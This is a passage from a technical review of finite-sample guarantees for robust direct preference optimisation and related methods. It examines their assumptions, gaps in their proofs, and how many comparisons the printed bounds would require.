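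The proofs assume that comparisons are independent so that they can use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the $n^{-1/2}$ sampling error. Real datasets violate this assumption when several comparisons share a rater or a prompt. Suppose 100 raters label 100 comparisons each, and the losses on any two comparisons by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The average loss then varies as much as it would with 10,000/(1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 1,700, independent comparisons. More labels from the same raters cannot raise that number above 2,000. A developer who does not know the correlation can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 100 rater averages, but the guarantee then holds with n = 100.

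The guarantees assume that comparisons are independent of each other, but the two responses within a comparison can be dependent. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. This changes the nominal distribution, but comparisons from separately drawn prompts remain independent.

### Bradley-Terry labels

In their proof for ordinary DPO, Xu and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model to show that the label errors average to zero at the true parameters. The faster $n^{-1/2}$ rate relies on this step. Their proof for robust DPO does not use the model. It needs a loss that is bounded and curves upwards, and for log-linear policies neither property depends on how raters choose.

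If the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, however, the robust minimiser may not represent anyone's preferences. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of all raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every response the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. Its loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for predicting the true proportions. A guarantee on the parameter error would still hold, but the parameters would converge to values that give all three responses equal reward.

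Sahu and Wells train on numerical reward scores instead of labels. They assume that the observed difference between two scores equals the true difference plus noise that averages to zero. A scoring model that systematically favours long responses violates this assumption, and more data from the same model would not correct the error.

### Bounded features and parameters

A log-linear policy scores response $y$ by $\theta^\top\psi(x,y)$, where the feature vector $\psi(x,y)$ has d entries and a norm of at most 1. Write $v=\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)$ for the feature difference between two responses. If the reference policy is also log-linear, with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the reward gap inside the DPO loss is $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top v$. The norm of $v$ is at most 2 and that of $\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ at most $2B$, so the gap lies between $-4\beta B$ and $4\beta B$.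 This range determines the largest loss $K$ and the curvature constant γ:

$$K=\log\!\big(1+e^{4\beta B}\big), \qquad \gamma=\frac{\beta^2 e^{4\beta B}}{(1+e^{4\beta B})^2}.$$

Xu and colleagues use the condition on the reference policy in their proof without listing it among their assumptions, while *TPO* states it explicitly.

A larger $B$ lets the policy represent stronger preferences but lowers the curvature constant. To represent a preference that 98 per cent of raters share, the policy needs a reward gap of 4, so $4\beta B$ must be at least 4. The curvature constant is then at most $0.018\beta^2$, about 14 times smaller than the logistic loss's curvature at a gap of zero. Ordinary training usually imposes no limit on the parameters. If the labels always favour the response that a scoring model scores higher, some θ may rank every training pair correctly, and scaling up that θ keeps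 lowering the training loss. Imposing a bound $B$ then puts the minimiser on the boundary, so it moves whenever $B$ changes.

The KL bound of Xu and colleagues also requires the best α to lie between two positive constants for every allowed θ. This fails at the reference policy, where both log ratios in the DPO loss are zero. Every comparison then has the same loss, log 2, which makes the best α zero. Xu and colleagues set aside the case α = 0 because the largest loss normally has a very small probability, but at the reference policy it has probability one. This case can arise because a sufficiently large radius can make the reference policy the robust minimiser. The gap looks repairable, since the worst-case weights depend only on differences between losses relative to α, and near the reference policy those differences shrink along with α.

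### Log-linear policies and the claim about neural networks

The log-linear form treats a whole response as a single choice with fixed features. But a language model generates one token at a time, and full fine-tuning changes its internal features. Even if a developer trains only the output layer, the log-probability of a response contains a normalising term for every token. These terms cancel between two responses only up to the first token where the responses differ.

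This matters because the second derivative of the DPO loss has two parts. Let $h$ be the difference between the two log ratios in the loss, and let $b$ be 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues derive

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell=\beta^2\sigma(\beta h)\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\nabla h\,\nabla h^\top+\beta\big(\sigma(\beta h)-b\big)\nabla^2 h .$$

The first part never curves downwards. For log-linear policies $h$ is linear in θ, so $\nabla^2 h=0$ and the second part vanishes.

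Xu and colleagues say that their analysis extends to neural policies if a smooth, twice differentiable network replaces $\theta^\top\psi$, and they do not regard the log-linear assumption as a significant limitation. Sahu and Wells make the same claim for their method. Neither set of conditions guarantees that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters, the property that turns a bound on the loss into a bound on the parameter error. The Hessian of Xu and colleagues' loss has a term in which the error in the predicted probability multiplies $\nabla^2 h$. Smoothness limits the size of $\nabla^2 h$ but not its sign, so this term can reduce the curvature of the loss. The term averages to zero wherever the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies exactly, but robust training usually moves the predictions away from those frequencies. The squared loss of Sahu and Wells has a corresponding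 term, in which the error in the predicted reward difference multiplies $\nabla^2 h$.

A network with two weights is enough to show the failure. Let $h=uv$ for scalar weights $u$ and $v$, with β = 1 and 83 per cent of raters preferring the first response. This $h$ is infinitely differentiable, but the expected loss is lowest wherever $uv=1.6$, which includes the points (1, 1.6), (2, 0.8) and (−1, −1.6). Even with unlimited data, two training runs could end at the first and last of these points, which are 3.8 apart, and both would be optimal. At $u=v=0$ the loss curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune language models using fewer resources, has the same structure on a larger scale because it writes each change to a weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices.

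A bound on the excess robust loss can still hold for neural networks, but it needs a bounded loss and a sampling-error bound that holds for every network in the class. The sampling-error bound will be larger for richer classes. One could recover a bound on the parameter error by measuring error in predicted reward gaps instead of weights, or by assuming that training stays close enough to the initial weights for the network to behave almost linearly.

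### Coverage

For a distribution $P$ over comparisons, collect the feature differences in the matrix

$$\Sigma_P=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[v\,v^\top\big].$$

The coverage assumption is that $w^\top\Sigma_P\, w\ge\lambda$ for every unit vector $w$ and every $P$ in the ambiguity set. This means that the squared feature difference along each direction must average at least λ, even after the worst permitted shift. Sahu and Wells require this at every round of their online training.

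A log-linear policy's loss depends on θ only through the inner products of θ with the feature differences between paired responses. Suppose one feature records the language of a response, and both responses to a prompt always use the prompt's language. The difference in that feature is then always zero, so its weight in θ can take any allowed value without changing the loss on any comparison. The weight still affects how often the trained model answers in another language.

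For this reason, coverage is necessary for bounding the parameter error but not the loss. Xu and colleagues first bound the excess robust loss for Wasserstein balls by $\sqrt{2K^2\log(2/\delta)/n}$, which does not involve λ. They use strong convexity, with constant γλ, only in the last step, to bound the parameter error. Extending the loss bound to all θ at once does not require coverage either. Sahu and Wells also criticise the absence of this extension.

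The matrix $\Sigma_P$ also doesn't depend on the labels, so a shift that changes only how raters judge the same pairs of responses doesn't change the coverage constant. Only shifts in the prompts and responses can weaken coverage.

### The radius at which coverage fails

Suppose the two responses differ along some feature direction in only a share p of the comparisons. Dropping those comparisons and rescaling the rest gives a distribution with density ratio 0 on the dropped share and 1/(1−p) elsewhere. No distribution that excludes them is closer to $P_0$ in any of the three reweighting distances. Once the radius reaches the distance from $P_0$ to this distribution, the ambiguity set includes it. The coverage constant is then zero, because this distribution has no information about the direction.

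| Distance | Radius at which coverage fails | For p = 0.05 | Smallest possible share at ρ = 0.02, for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | p | 0.050 | 3.0% |
| Chi-squared | p/(1−p) | 0.053 | 1.9% |
| KL | −log(1−p) | 0.051 | 1.3% |

At a radius of 0.2, each direction must be covered by more than 20 per cent of the comparisons under TV, 17 per cent under chi-squared and 18 per cent under KL. A feature that distinguishes only between answers to medical questions would not meet this requirement if such questions made up 1 per cent of the data. Collecting more comparisons from the same source does not help, because the share stays the same.

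Even before coverage fails, weaker coverage increases the number of comparisons required, which grows as $1/\lambda^2$ under the slow rate. If this direction has the weakest coverage and its informative comparisons all carry the same amount of information, the fall from 5 to 1.3 per cent under KL multiplies the requirement by about 14. The radius affects the Wasserstein bound of Xu and colleagues through λ, although it does not appear in the bound explicitly.

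Coverage is much safer in directions where almost all comparisons differ. If the differences along a direction follow a bell curve centred on zero, a radius of 0.2 leaves about 35 per cent of the nominal coverage under TV or KL, and at least 37 per cent under chi-squared. Learned features are often spread out this way, but indicators for rare topics or languages are not.

A Wasserstein ball can contain a distribution with no variation along some direction, even if every comparison under the nominal distribution $P_0$ is informative about that direction. Suppose that comparisons can move freely in feature space and that the distance between two comparisons is the Euclidean distance between their feature differences. Let $\lambda_0$ be the nominal coverage constant, the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{P_0}$, and let $w$ be the corresponding unit eigenvector. Replacing each feature difference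 $v$ by $v-(w^\top v)\,w$ removes all variation along $w$. The mean squared distance moved is $\mathbb{E}(w^\top v)^2=\lambda_0$, so a ball of radius $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ in the Wasserstein distance of order 2 contains the resulting distribution. At a smaller radius $\rho$, coverage can fall to $(\sqrt{\lambda_0}-\rho)^2$.

That limit is small in high dimensions. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{P_0}$ add up to the mean squared length of $v$, which is at most 4, so the smallest of the d eigenvalues, $\lambda_0$, is at most 4/d. With d = 4096, the width of the hidden layers in LLaMA-3.1-8B, $\lambda_0$ is at most 0.00098. The critical radius, at which coverage fails, is then at most about 0.03, while feature differences can be up to 2 long. If the two responses are independent draws from one policy, as Xu and colleagues assume, the mean squared length is at most 2 and the critical radius is at most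 about 0.02. For a network that behaves linearly in a billion trainable weights, with features scaled to norm 1, the critical radius is at most about 0.00006.

This calculation allows more movement than real text does, because not every point in feature space corresponds to a pair of responses. A metric that assigns larger distances to some movements would also raise the threshold.

Sahu and Wells point out that earlier robust bounds seem not to depend on the dimension d only because the dependence is inside the coverage constant. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) finds the same limit, of order 1/d, for a similar condition on the optimal policy alone. That paper can drop the condition by using optimal design, which means choosing the most informative data to collect. In robust training, a better design could raise $\lambda_0$ towards 4/d,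 but it could not raise the Wasserstein threshold above $2/\sqrt{d}$.

### Weaker conditions for robust training

Coverage under every distribution is sufficient for a bound on the parameter error, but it is more than the bound needs. For log-linear policies and under mild conditions, a minimax theorem supplies a distribution $P^*$ in the ambiguity set that is worst for the robust minimiser $\theta_\rho$ and for which $\theta_\rho$ is in turn the best choice. For every allowed θ,

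$$L_\rho(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[\ell(z;\theta)]\;\ge\;L_\rho(\theta_\rho)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(\theta-\theta_\rho)^\top\Sigma_{P^*}(\theta-\theta_\rho).$$

Coverage under $P^*$ alone therefore turns a small excess robust loss into a small parameter error.

For KL, nominal coverage then suffices as long as the best α at $\theta_\rho$ is positive. The distribution $P^*$ weights comparisons in proportion to $e^{\ell/\alpha}$, and losses lie between 0 and $K$, so no comparison's weight falls below $e^{-K/\alpha}$ times its nominal value. The coverage constant under $P^*$ is therefore at least $e^{-K/\alpha}\lambda_0$, even at radii where the original assumption fails. But with $K=4$ and α = 1, the guaranteed constant is only 2 per cent of the nominal one, and the slow rate then requires about 3,000 times as many comparisons. TV and chi-squared have no such minimum weight, because their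 worst-case distributions can give zero weight to the comparisons with the lowest losses.

*TPO* defines coverage on prompts after their worst-case perturbation, separately for each group of raters and each θ. It still assumes log-linear policies and norm limits, and its features must be bounded on both the original and the perturbed prompts. Its rate depends on the number of comparisons in the smallest group.

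### Coverage in chi-squared regularised preference optimisation

Researchers have relaxed the assumptions further in a neighbouring problem, where the population stays the same but the trained policy drifts towards responses that the comparisons barely cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage there by the average density ratio between a policy and the reference policy that generated the data:

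$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If the reference policy gives a good response with probability one half and an obscure response with probability 1 in 10,000, a policy that always gives the good response has a coefficient of 2, while one that always gives the obscure response has a coefficient of 10,000. For methods such as DPO, the required sample size typically grows with the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. A single-policy guarantee depends only on the benchmark policy's coefficient, which is 2 if the benchmark always gives the good response.

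Huang and colleagues obtain a single-policy guarantee by changing one line of DPO. They replace the logarithm of each probability ratio with a different function, which corresponds to penalising both the chi-squared and KL divergences from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) gives the chi-squared divergence, defined with a factor of one half, as $\tfrac12(C^\pi-1)$, so the penalty acts directly on the coverage coefficient. For the policy that always gives the obscure response, the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000, but the KL divergence is only 9.2. A policy can therefore move far outside the data while its KL divergence stays small.

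The result does not require log-linear policies, though according to Huang and colleagues, an earlier method with a single-policy guarantee did. Another approach adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, but its guarantee requires a convexity condition on the policy class that language models do not satisfy. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails without this condition.

Their own theorem still assumes Bradley-Terry labels and a bounded reward. For general preferences, such as the cycle among A, B and C, they seek an approximate Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats by more than a small margin. They prove that coverage of a single policy is not enough to find one. An iterative version of their method, in which the policy trains against itself, finds one under a condition stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than coverage of every policy.

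None of these results protects against a change of population, because the guarantees cover only the reward that produced the training labels, on the prompts the raters saw.

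## How is the first guarantee for robust DPO proved, and how much data does it ask for?

Xu and colleagues published their guarantees for robust DPO at NeurIPS 2025. They assume log-linear policies, bounded parameters, and coverage under every distribution in the ambiguity set. The proof is short and its constants are explicit, so we can calculate that the guarantee requires 2.7 billion comparisons for one ordinary-looking choice of settings.

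### The bounds

For a Wasserstein ball, the theorem of Xu and colleagues states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_\rho\|^2\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\lambda^2 n}}.$$

Here $K$ is the largest possible loss, γ the curvature constant and λ the coverage constant, with $K$ and γ set by β and $B$ as before. Bringing the parameter error down to ε therefore takes at most

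$$n=\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\lambda^2\varepsilon^4}$$

comparisons. The radius ρ and the dimension d enter only through λ.

For a KL ball the bound is

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_\rho\|^2\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{8\,\alpha_{\max}^2\,e^{L/\alpha_{\min}}\log(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\lambda^2 n}},$$

where $L$ is an upper bound on the loss, for which $K$ will do, and the best α has to lie between $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\max}$ for every allowed θ.

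To have something to compare these with, Xu and colleagues also prove a bound for ordinary DPO. Write $\hat\Sigma$ for the average of $vv^\top$ over the n comparisons in the dataset, where $v$ is the feature difference between the two responses, and $\theta^*$ for the true parameters. For any $\kappa>0$, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma+\kappa I}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{4\beta^2}{\gamma^2n}\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)+2\kappa B^2}.$$

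The norm on the left weights each direction by how much the dataset varies along it, $\|w\|_M^2=w^\top Mw$. The ridge term κ only makes the matrix invertible. If κ stays fixed, the right-hand side never falls below $2\sqrt{2\kappa}B$, however many comparisons there are. But the bound holds for every positive κ, and letting κ shrink to zero removes the term. If the dataset also has coverage of at least λ in every direction, then

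$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{16\beta^2\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{\gamma^2\lambda n}.$$

The squared error now falls as 1/n, where the robust bounds have $1/\sqrt n$.

### The proof for Wasserstein balls

The numbers below are for β = 0.1, B = 1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. These values give $K=0.913$ and γ = 0.0024.

The proof begins with the dual formula for the Wasserstein worst case at a fixed θ. Write $\varphi_\alpha(z)$ for the quantity averaged in that formula: the highest value that the loss minus the movement penalty can reach when the comparison $z$ moves. The population and sample versions of the formula differ only in this average, so

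$$\big|L_\rho(\theta)-\hat L_\rho(\theta)\big|\;\le\;\sup_{\alpha\ge0}\Big|\mathbb{E}\,\varphi_\alpha(z)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\alpha(z_i)\Big|.$$

The formula's other term, $\alpha\rho^p$, has cancelled, which is why the radius does not appear in the theorem.

Next comes Hoeffding's inequality, which needs $\varphi_\alpha$ to stay within fixed limits. It does. Leaving a comparison where it is costs nothing and losses are never negative, so $\varphi_\alpha\ge0$. The movement penalty can only subtract, so $\varphi_\alpha\le K$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

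$$\big|L_\rho(\theta)-\hat L_\rho(\theta)\big|\;\le\;K\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is 0.0039 in the example.

The proof uses coverage and curvature separately, and both concern only the population. For a log-linear policy, the second derivative of the loss on one comparison is at least $\gamma\,vv^\top$. Averaging over any distribution $P$ in the ball gives at least $\gamma\Sigma_P$, which coverage makes at least $\gamma\lambda$ in every direction. Each expected loss therefore remains convex after subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so the robust loss has the same property and curves upwards by at least $\gamma\lambda$ everywhere. This argument needs no derivative of the maximum, which helps because the worst distribution can jump as $\theta$ changes.

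To combine the two parts, Xu and colleagues split the excess robust loss into three:

$$L_\rho(\hat\theta)-L_\rho(\theta_\rho)=\big[L_\rho(\hat\theta)-\hat L_\rho(\hat\theta)\big]+\big[\hat L_\rho(\hat\theta)-\hat L_\rho(\theta_\rho)\big]+\big[\hat L_\rho(\theta_\rho)-L_\rho(\theta_\rho)\big].$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative because $\hat\theta$ minimises the sample robust loss. Each outer bracket is a difference between the population and sample robust losses, so Hoeffding's bound applies to both. The excess robust loss is therefore at most $\sqrt{2K^2\log(2/\delta)/n}$. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.0078.

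This figure is respectable given that training can lower the loss by at most 0.18. The reference policy has a loss of 0.693 on every comparison, and no policy in this class can get below 0.513.

The last step of the proof makes the bound vacuous. It uses strong convexity to turn the bound on the loss into one on the squared parameter error, which means dividing by γλ/2 and so multiplying the bound by about 83,000. A bound of 0.0078 on the loss becomes a bound of 653 on the squared parameter error. Both parameter vectors have a norm of at most 1, so their squared distance is already known to be at most 4.

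### Where the square root is lost

The proof bounds the sampling error at $\hat\theta$ and at $\theta_\rho$ separately, then adds the two bounds. When the two vectors are close, their sampling errors are nearly the same, so most of the error would cancel if the errors were compared directly.

Estimating an average shows how much this can cost. Take 10,000 draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and estimate the mean by minimising the average of $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The sampling error of this loss at a given θ is

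$$\frac12\Big(\frac1n\sum_i x_i^2-1\Big)-\theta\,\bar x .$$

The first part is typically about 0.007, but it does not depend on θ, so it shifts the whole curve up or down. Only the second part moves the minimum, and it is small when θ is small. Adding up the sampling errors at the two points gives upper bounds of about 0.014 on the excess loss and $\sqrt{2\times0.014}$, or 0.17, on the error in the mean, whereas the actual error is typically 0.01.

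In general, if the loss has curvature at least $\mu$ and the parameter error is $r$, the separate bounds give $\tfrac\mu2r^2\le C/\sqrt n$, so $r$ falls as $n^{-1/4}$. Comparing the two points directly gives $\tfrac\mu2r^2\le Cr/\sqrt n$, and cancelling one factor of $r$ leaves $r\le 2C/(\mu\sqrt n)$.

The proof for ordinary DPO gets that extra factor of $r$ from the gradient. At the true parameters, the gradient of the sample loss is

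$$g=-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n V_i\,v_i ,$$

where $V_i$ is the label (1 or 0) minus the probability that the true parameters assign to a label of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model each $V_i$ averages to zero, the $V_i$ are independent, and none exceeds 1 in size. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms then shows that the squared length of $g$, measured in the norm that matches $\hat\Sigma$, is at most $4\beta^2(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. Since $\hat\theta$ has a sample loss no higher than $\theta^*$ does, curvature gives

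$$\frac\gamma2\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma}^2\;\le\;-g^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\;\le\;\|g\|_{\hat\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma},$$

and dividing both sides by the distance leaves a bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

The step that treats the gradient as an average of independent terms fails for robust training. The gradient of the sample robust loss is computed on comparisons that are reweighted or moved according to the worst case, which depends on the whole sample. Under a KL ball, raising the loss of one comparison changes the weight of every other one. Under a Wasserstein ball, the distance each comparison moves depends on the best α, which training computes from all n comparisons.

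Xu and colleagues describe the obstacle a little differently, noting that the gradient of the worst-case loss is not the worst case of the gradients. This does not by itself rule out a gradient argument, because where the worst distribution is unique, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the expected loss under that distribution. The dependence between terms is harder to handle. It arises through a single number, α, a fact Sahu and Wells later used to claim a faster rate.

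### The KL version

The proof for KL balls takes the same steps but uses the KL dual formula. The optimal α is bounded above because of the formula's $\alpha\rho$ term and below by the assumed minimum. For α within these bounds, the gap between the population and sample values is at most $\alpha_{\max}$ times the sampling error in the average of $e^{\ell/\alpha}$.

Hoeffding's inequality depends on the squared range of the quantity being averaged. Here that quantity is $e^{\ell/\alpha}$, which can be as large as $e^{L/\alpha_{\min}}$, so the squared range should contribute a factor of $e^{2L/\alpha_{\min}}$. The lemma of Xu and colleagues has $e^{L/\alpha_{\min}}$ instead, and the theorem uses the same factor. The KL bound of Sahu and Wells has the exponential outside the square root, which is consistent with the larger exponent.

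In the running example with ρ = 0.2, losses lie between 0.513 and 0.913, and the best α is never above about 0.31. If the best α also never falls below 0.1, the theorem as printed improves on the trivial bound of 4 only from about 3 trillion comparisons. Correcting the exponent raises that to about 26 quadrillion. Much of this requirement can be avoided by subtracting the smallest possible loss from the loss on every comparison. This lowers the population and sample robust losses by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change, but it cuts the largest value of $e^{\ell/\alpha}$ from about 9,200 to 55. The corrected requirement then drops to roughly 900 billion comparisons.

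### An inequality for fixed parameters, applied to fitted ones

The lemma of Xu and colleagues applies Hoeffding's inequality at a θ fixed in advance, but the proof then uses the lemma at $\hat\theta$, which training chose for its low loss on the sample.

The inequality's guarantee can fail after a choice like that. For example, 1,000 predictors might each guess the labels of 100 comparisons at random, independently of each other. For any one predictor named in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that it gets between 37 and 63 right. But the probability that at least one of the thousand gets 64 or more right is about 96 per cent, so the best performer's score will nearly always fall outside that range.

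Sahu and Wells raise this objection against the Wasserstein and KL analyses of robust DPO, and they extend it to the dual variable, which training also computes from the data. Xu and colleagues address the dual variable by arguing that the bound holds for all α simultaneously because the constant $K$ is the same for every α. This does not follow, because a common constant means only that each α has the same small probability of failure, and the failures for different α can still happen on different samples.

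Only one of the three brackets in the decomposition, $L_\rho(\hat\theta)-\hat L_\rho(\hat\theta)$, needs a bound that holds for all θ and α at once. In $\hat L_\rho(\theta_\rho)-L_\rho(\theta_\rho)$ the parameters are fixed, and one can evaluate the sample formula at the population's best α, which is also fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly.

A covering argument supplies it. Place a grid of points in the ball of allowed parameters so that every θ lies within distance $r$ of a grid point. At most $(1+2B/r)^d$ points are needed. Apply Hoeffding's inequality at each of these $N$ points with failure probability δ/N, so that the chance of any failure is still at most δ. This replaces log(2/δ) with

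$$\log\frac{2N}{\delta}\;\le\;\log\frac2\delta+d\log\!\Big(1+\frac{2B}{r}\Big).$$

The loss changes by at most $2\beta$ per unit of distance between grid points, which adds at most $4\beta r$ to the sampling error. With $r=1/\sqrt n$, this extra term is no larger than the sampling error, and the logarithm is of order $d\log n$.

The proof handles α with a second grid. For Wasserstein balls, the best α is at most $K/\rho^p$, because $\alpha\rho^p$ is part of the robust loss, which is at most $K$. A grid over $[0, K/\rho^p]$ adds another logarithm to the bound, and the radius $\rho$ appears only inside that logarithm.

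Sahu and Wells carry out this argument for their own method, which fits differences in reward scores with a squared loss. Their slow-rate bound on the squared parameter error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log n+\log\alpha_{\max}+\log(T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds of online training and n the number of comparisons in each round. The DPO loss is also bounded and changes at a limited rate with θ, so the same steps repair the theorem for robust DPO. The exponent of n survives apart from the logarithm. Sahu and Wells describe the rate of Xu and colleagues as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for the squared error, which is what the theorem becomes after the repair, although the printed version contains no d.

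The repair makes the bound much weaker at realistic sizes. With d = 100 and 100,000 comparisons, adding $d\log n$ to log(2/δ) raises the bound on the excess robust loss from 0.008 to about 0.14, most of the 0.18 that training could gain in total. The dimension also affects the bound through λ. In the best case, where λ is proportional to 1/d, the required n grows as d² in the printed theorem and roughly as d³ in the repaired one, compared with d² for ordinary DPO.

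Other methods can replace the covering argument. Sahu and Wells mention algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained parameters change when one comparison is replaced. For KL balls, Rademacher complexity (a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise) would give a bound in which the dimension remains only in λ. The KL formula depends on the sample only through averages of $e^{\ell/\alpha}$, and for a log-linear policy each loss depends on θ only through the inner product $\theta^\top v$. Standard Rademacher bounds for linear functions depend on the lengths of θ and $v$, not on d. This argument does not carry over directly to Wasserstein balls, where the search for the worst nearby comparison changes with θ in a more complicated way.

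Xu and colleagues' revision, dated January 2026, still states the Wasserstein theorem without a term in $d$, and its proof outline still goes directly from a bounded loss to Hoeffding's inequality. Sahu and Wells set out the objection in a text dated April 2026. They identify a gap in the proof, which is not evidence that the $n^{-1/4}$ rate for the parameter error is too optimistic.

### How much data the printed bound asks for

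Leaving the repair aside, the printed theorem starts to say something when its right-hand side falls below 4. In the running example,

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\times0.913^2\times3.69}{(0.0024026\times0.01)^2\,n}}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{4.26\times10^{10}}{n}}\;\le\;4\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge2.66\times10^9 .$$

So the guarantee gives no useful bound below about 2.7 billion comparisons. Labelling that many at 30 seconds each would take raters about 22 million hours. Guaranteeing a parameter error of 0.1 would take 426 trillion comparisons.

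For ordinary DPO with d = 100 and the ridge term dropped, the bound on the squared parameter error is $2.85\times10^8/n$, where n is the number of comparisons. This bound falls below 4 at about 71 million comparisons. Bounding the parameter error itself by 0.1 takes about 29 billion.

With 100,000 comparisons, both bounds are too large to be informative, at 653 for robust DPO and 2,855 for ordinary DPO. The robust bound is smaller up to about 1.9 million comparisons because its $1/\sqrt n$ rate starts lower when the constants are this large. This does not show that robust training learns faster from small datasets.

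The choice of β and $B$ explains a good part of these figures. With β = 0.1 and B = 1 the reward gap can never exceed 0.4, so the policy cannot predict that more than 60 per cent of raters prefer a response. The labels then carry very little information about θ, even though θ can change the policy's odds between two responses by a factor of 55. The point at which each bound beats the trivial one, which is $4B^2$ in general, depends on β and $B$ only through their product:

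| βB | Largest share the policy can predict | Wasserstein DPO | Ordinary DPO, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 2.7 billion | 71 million |
| 0.4 | 83% | 117 million | 13 million |
| 1 | 98% | 955 million | 132 million |

Allowing stronger preferences initially reduces the amount of data required, because the parameters have more effect on the predictions. Beyond some point, the curvature constant becomes so small that the data requirement rises again.

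All these numbers are upper bounds. Under its assumptions, the theorem shows that 2.7 billion comparisons are enough to guarantee something about the parameters. Showing that this many are necessary would require a proof that every method fails with fewer, and Xu and colleagues prove no such lower bound.

The real requirement is probably far smaller. Robust DPO becomes ordinary DPO as the radius ρ goes to zero, but the robust bound does not depend on ρ, so it still requires 2.7 billion samples. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the other bound requires only 71 million samples for ordinary DPO, so the robust bound is at least 37 times too large at a radius of zero.

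Some of the slack can be removed without any new idea. The proof lets $\varphi_\alpha$ range from 0 to 0.913, but the loss never falls below 0.513, so the true range is 0.4. Using this range lowers the robust requirement to about 510 million. The bound for ordinary DPO has similar slack. Each label error $V_i$ takes one of two values exactly 1 apart, which permits a constant four times smaller than the one in the proof, and a rounding step near the end inflates the requirement by another factor of almost three. Tightening both lowers the requirement from 71 million to about 6 million.

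Large-sample theory gives a rough idea of how hard the problem actually is for ordinary DPO. If coverage is 0.01 in each of the 100 directions and reward gaps are close to zero, the typical squared error of the unconstrained estimate is about 4 million divided by n. Reducing it to 4, which is no better than the trivial error, therefore takes about a million comparisons. The printed bound for ordinary DPO requires about 70 times as many. A better proof could reduce that number but would not make the problem easy, because weak preferences spread over 100 poorly covered directions are hard to learn.

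## Can robust training learn as fast as ordinary preference training?

Xu and colleagues bound the squared parameter error at order $1/n$ for ordinary DPO, but only at order $1/\sqrt n$ for robust DPO. Sahu and Wells try to close that gap with a different training method, and in the April 2026 version of their paper they claim that robustness "carries no statistical efficiency cost". The $1/n$ rate itself is credible, because standard theory gives it for a fixed nominal distribution once the dataset is large enough. But the paper's finite-sample theorems support much less than the claim, because one proof has gaps, the constants can be extremely large, and neither theorem covers robust DPO.

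### Regression on reward differences

The method they start from is REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in *REBEL* (2024) as a simpler form of reinforcement learning. REBEL works in rounds. At the start of a round, the current policy $\pi_{\theta_t}$ generates two responses to each prompt, and a reward function gives each response a numerical score. Training then uses least squares to fit the change in the policy's log-probabilities to the score difference $\Delta r$:

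$$\ell_t(z;\theta)=\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\Delta r\right)^2 .$$

Here β is the inverse of the step size, and it limits how far the policy moves in one round. Suppose the policy gives two responses equal probability, the first scores 1.6 higher, and β = 2. The loss is zero when the log-odds of the first response rise by 1.6/2 = 0.8, which makes it 2.2 times as likely as the second. Another round with the same scores makes it 5 times as likely. Gao and colleagues stress that this method needs neither the additional networks nor the clipping rules that keep older policy-gradient methods stable.

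In each round, Sahu and Wells replace the average squared error with the largest expected squared error over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball of joint distributions of prompts, responses and score differences. This allows for changes in what users ask and in how they value the answers.

For a log-linear policy with feature difference $v$, the squared loss is $(\beta(\theta-\theta_t)^\top v-\Delta r)^2$, and its second derivative is $2\beta^2vv^\top$ for every θ. The bounds therefore don't contain γ, the curvature constant of DPO's logistic loss, which at $\beta B=1$ is less than a hundredth of the squared loss's $2\beta^2$. The logistic loss flattens as the reward gap grows because votes hardly distinguish a gap of 4 from a gap of 5, whereas numerical scores distinguish them as easily as 0 from 1.

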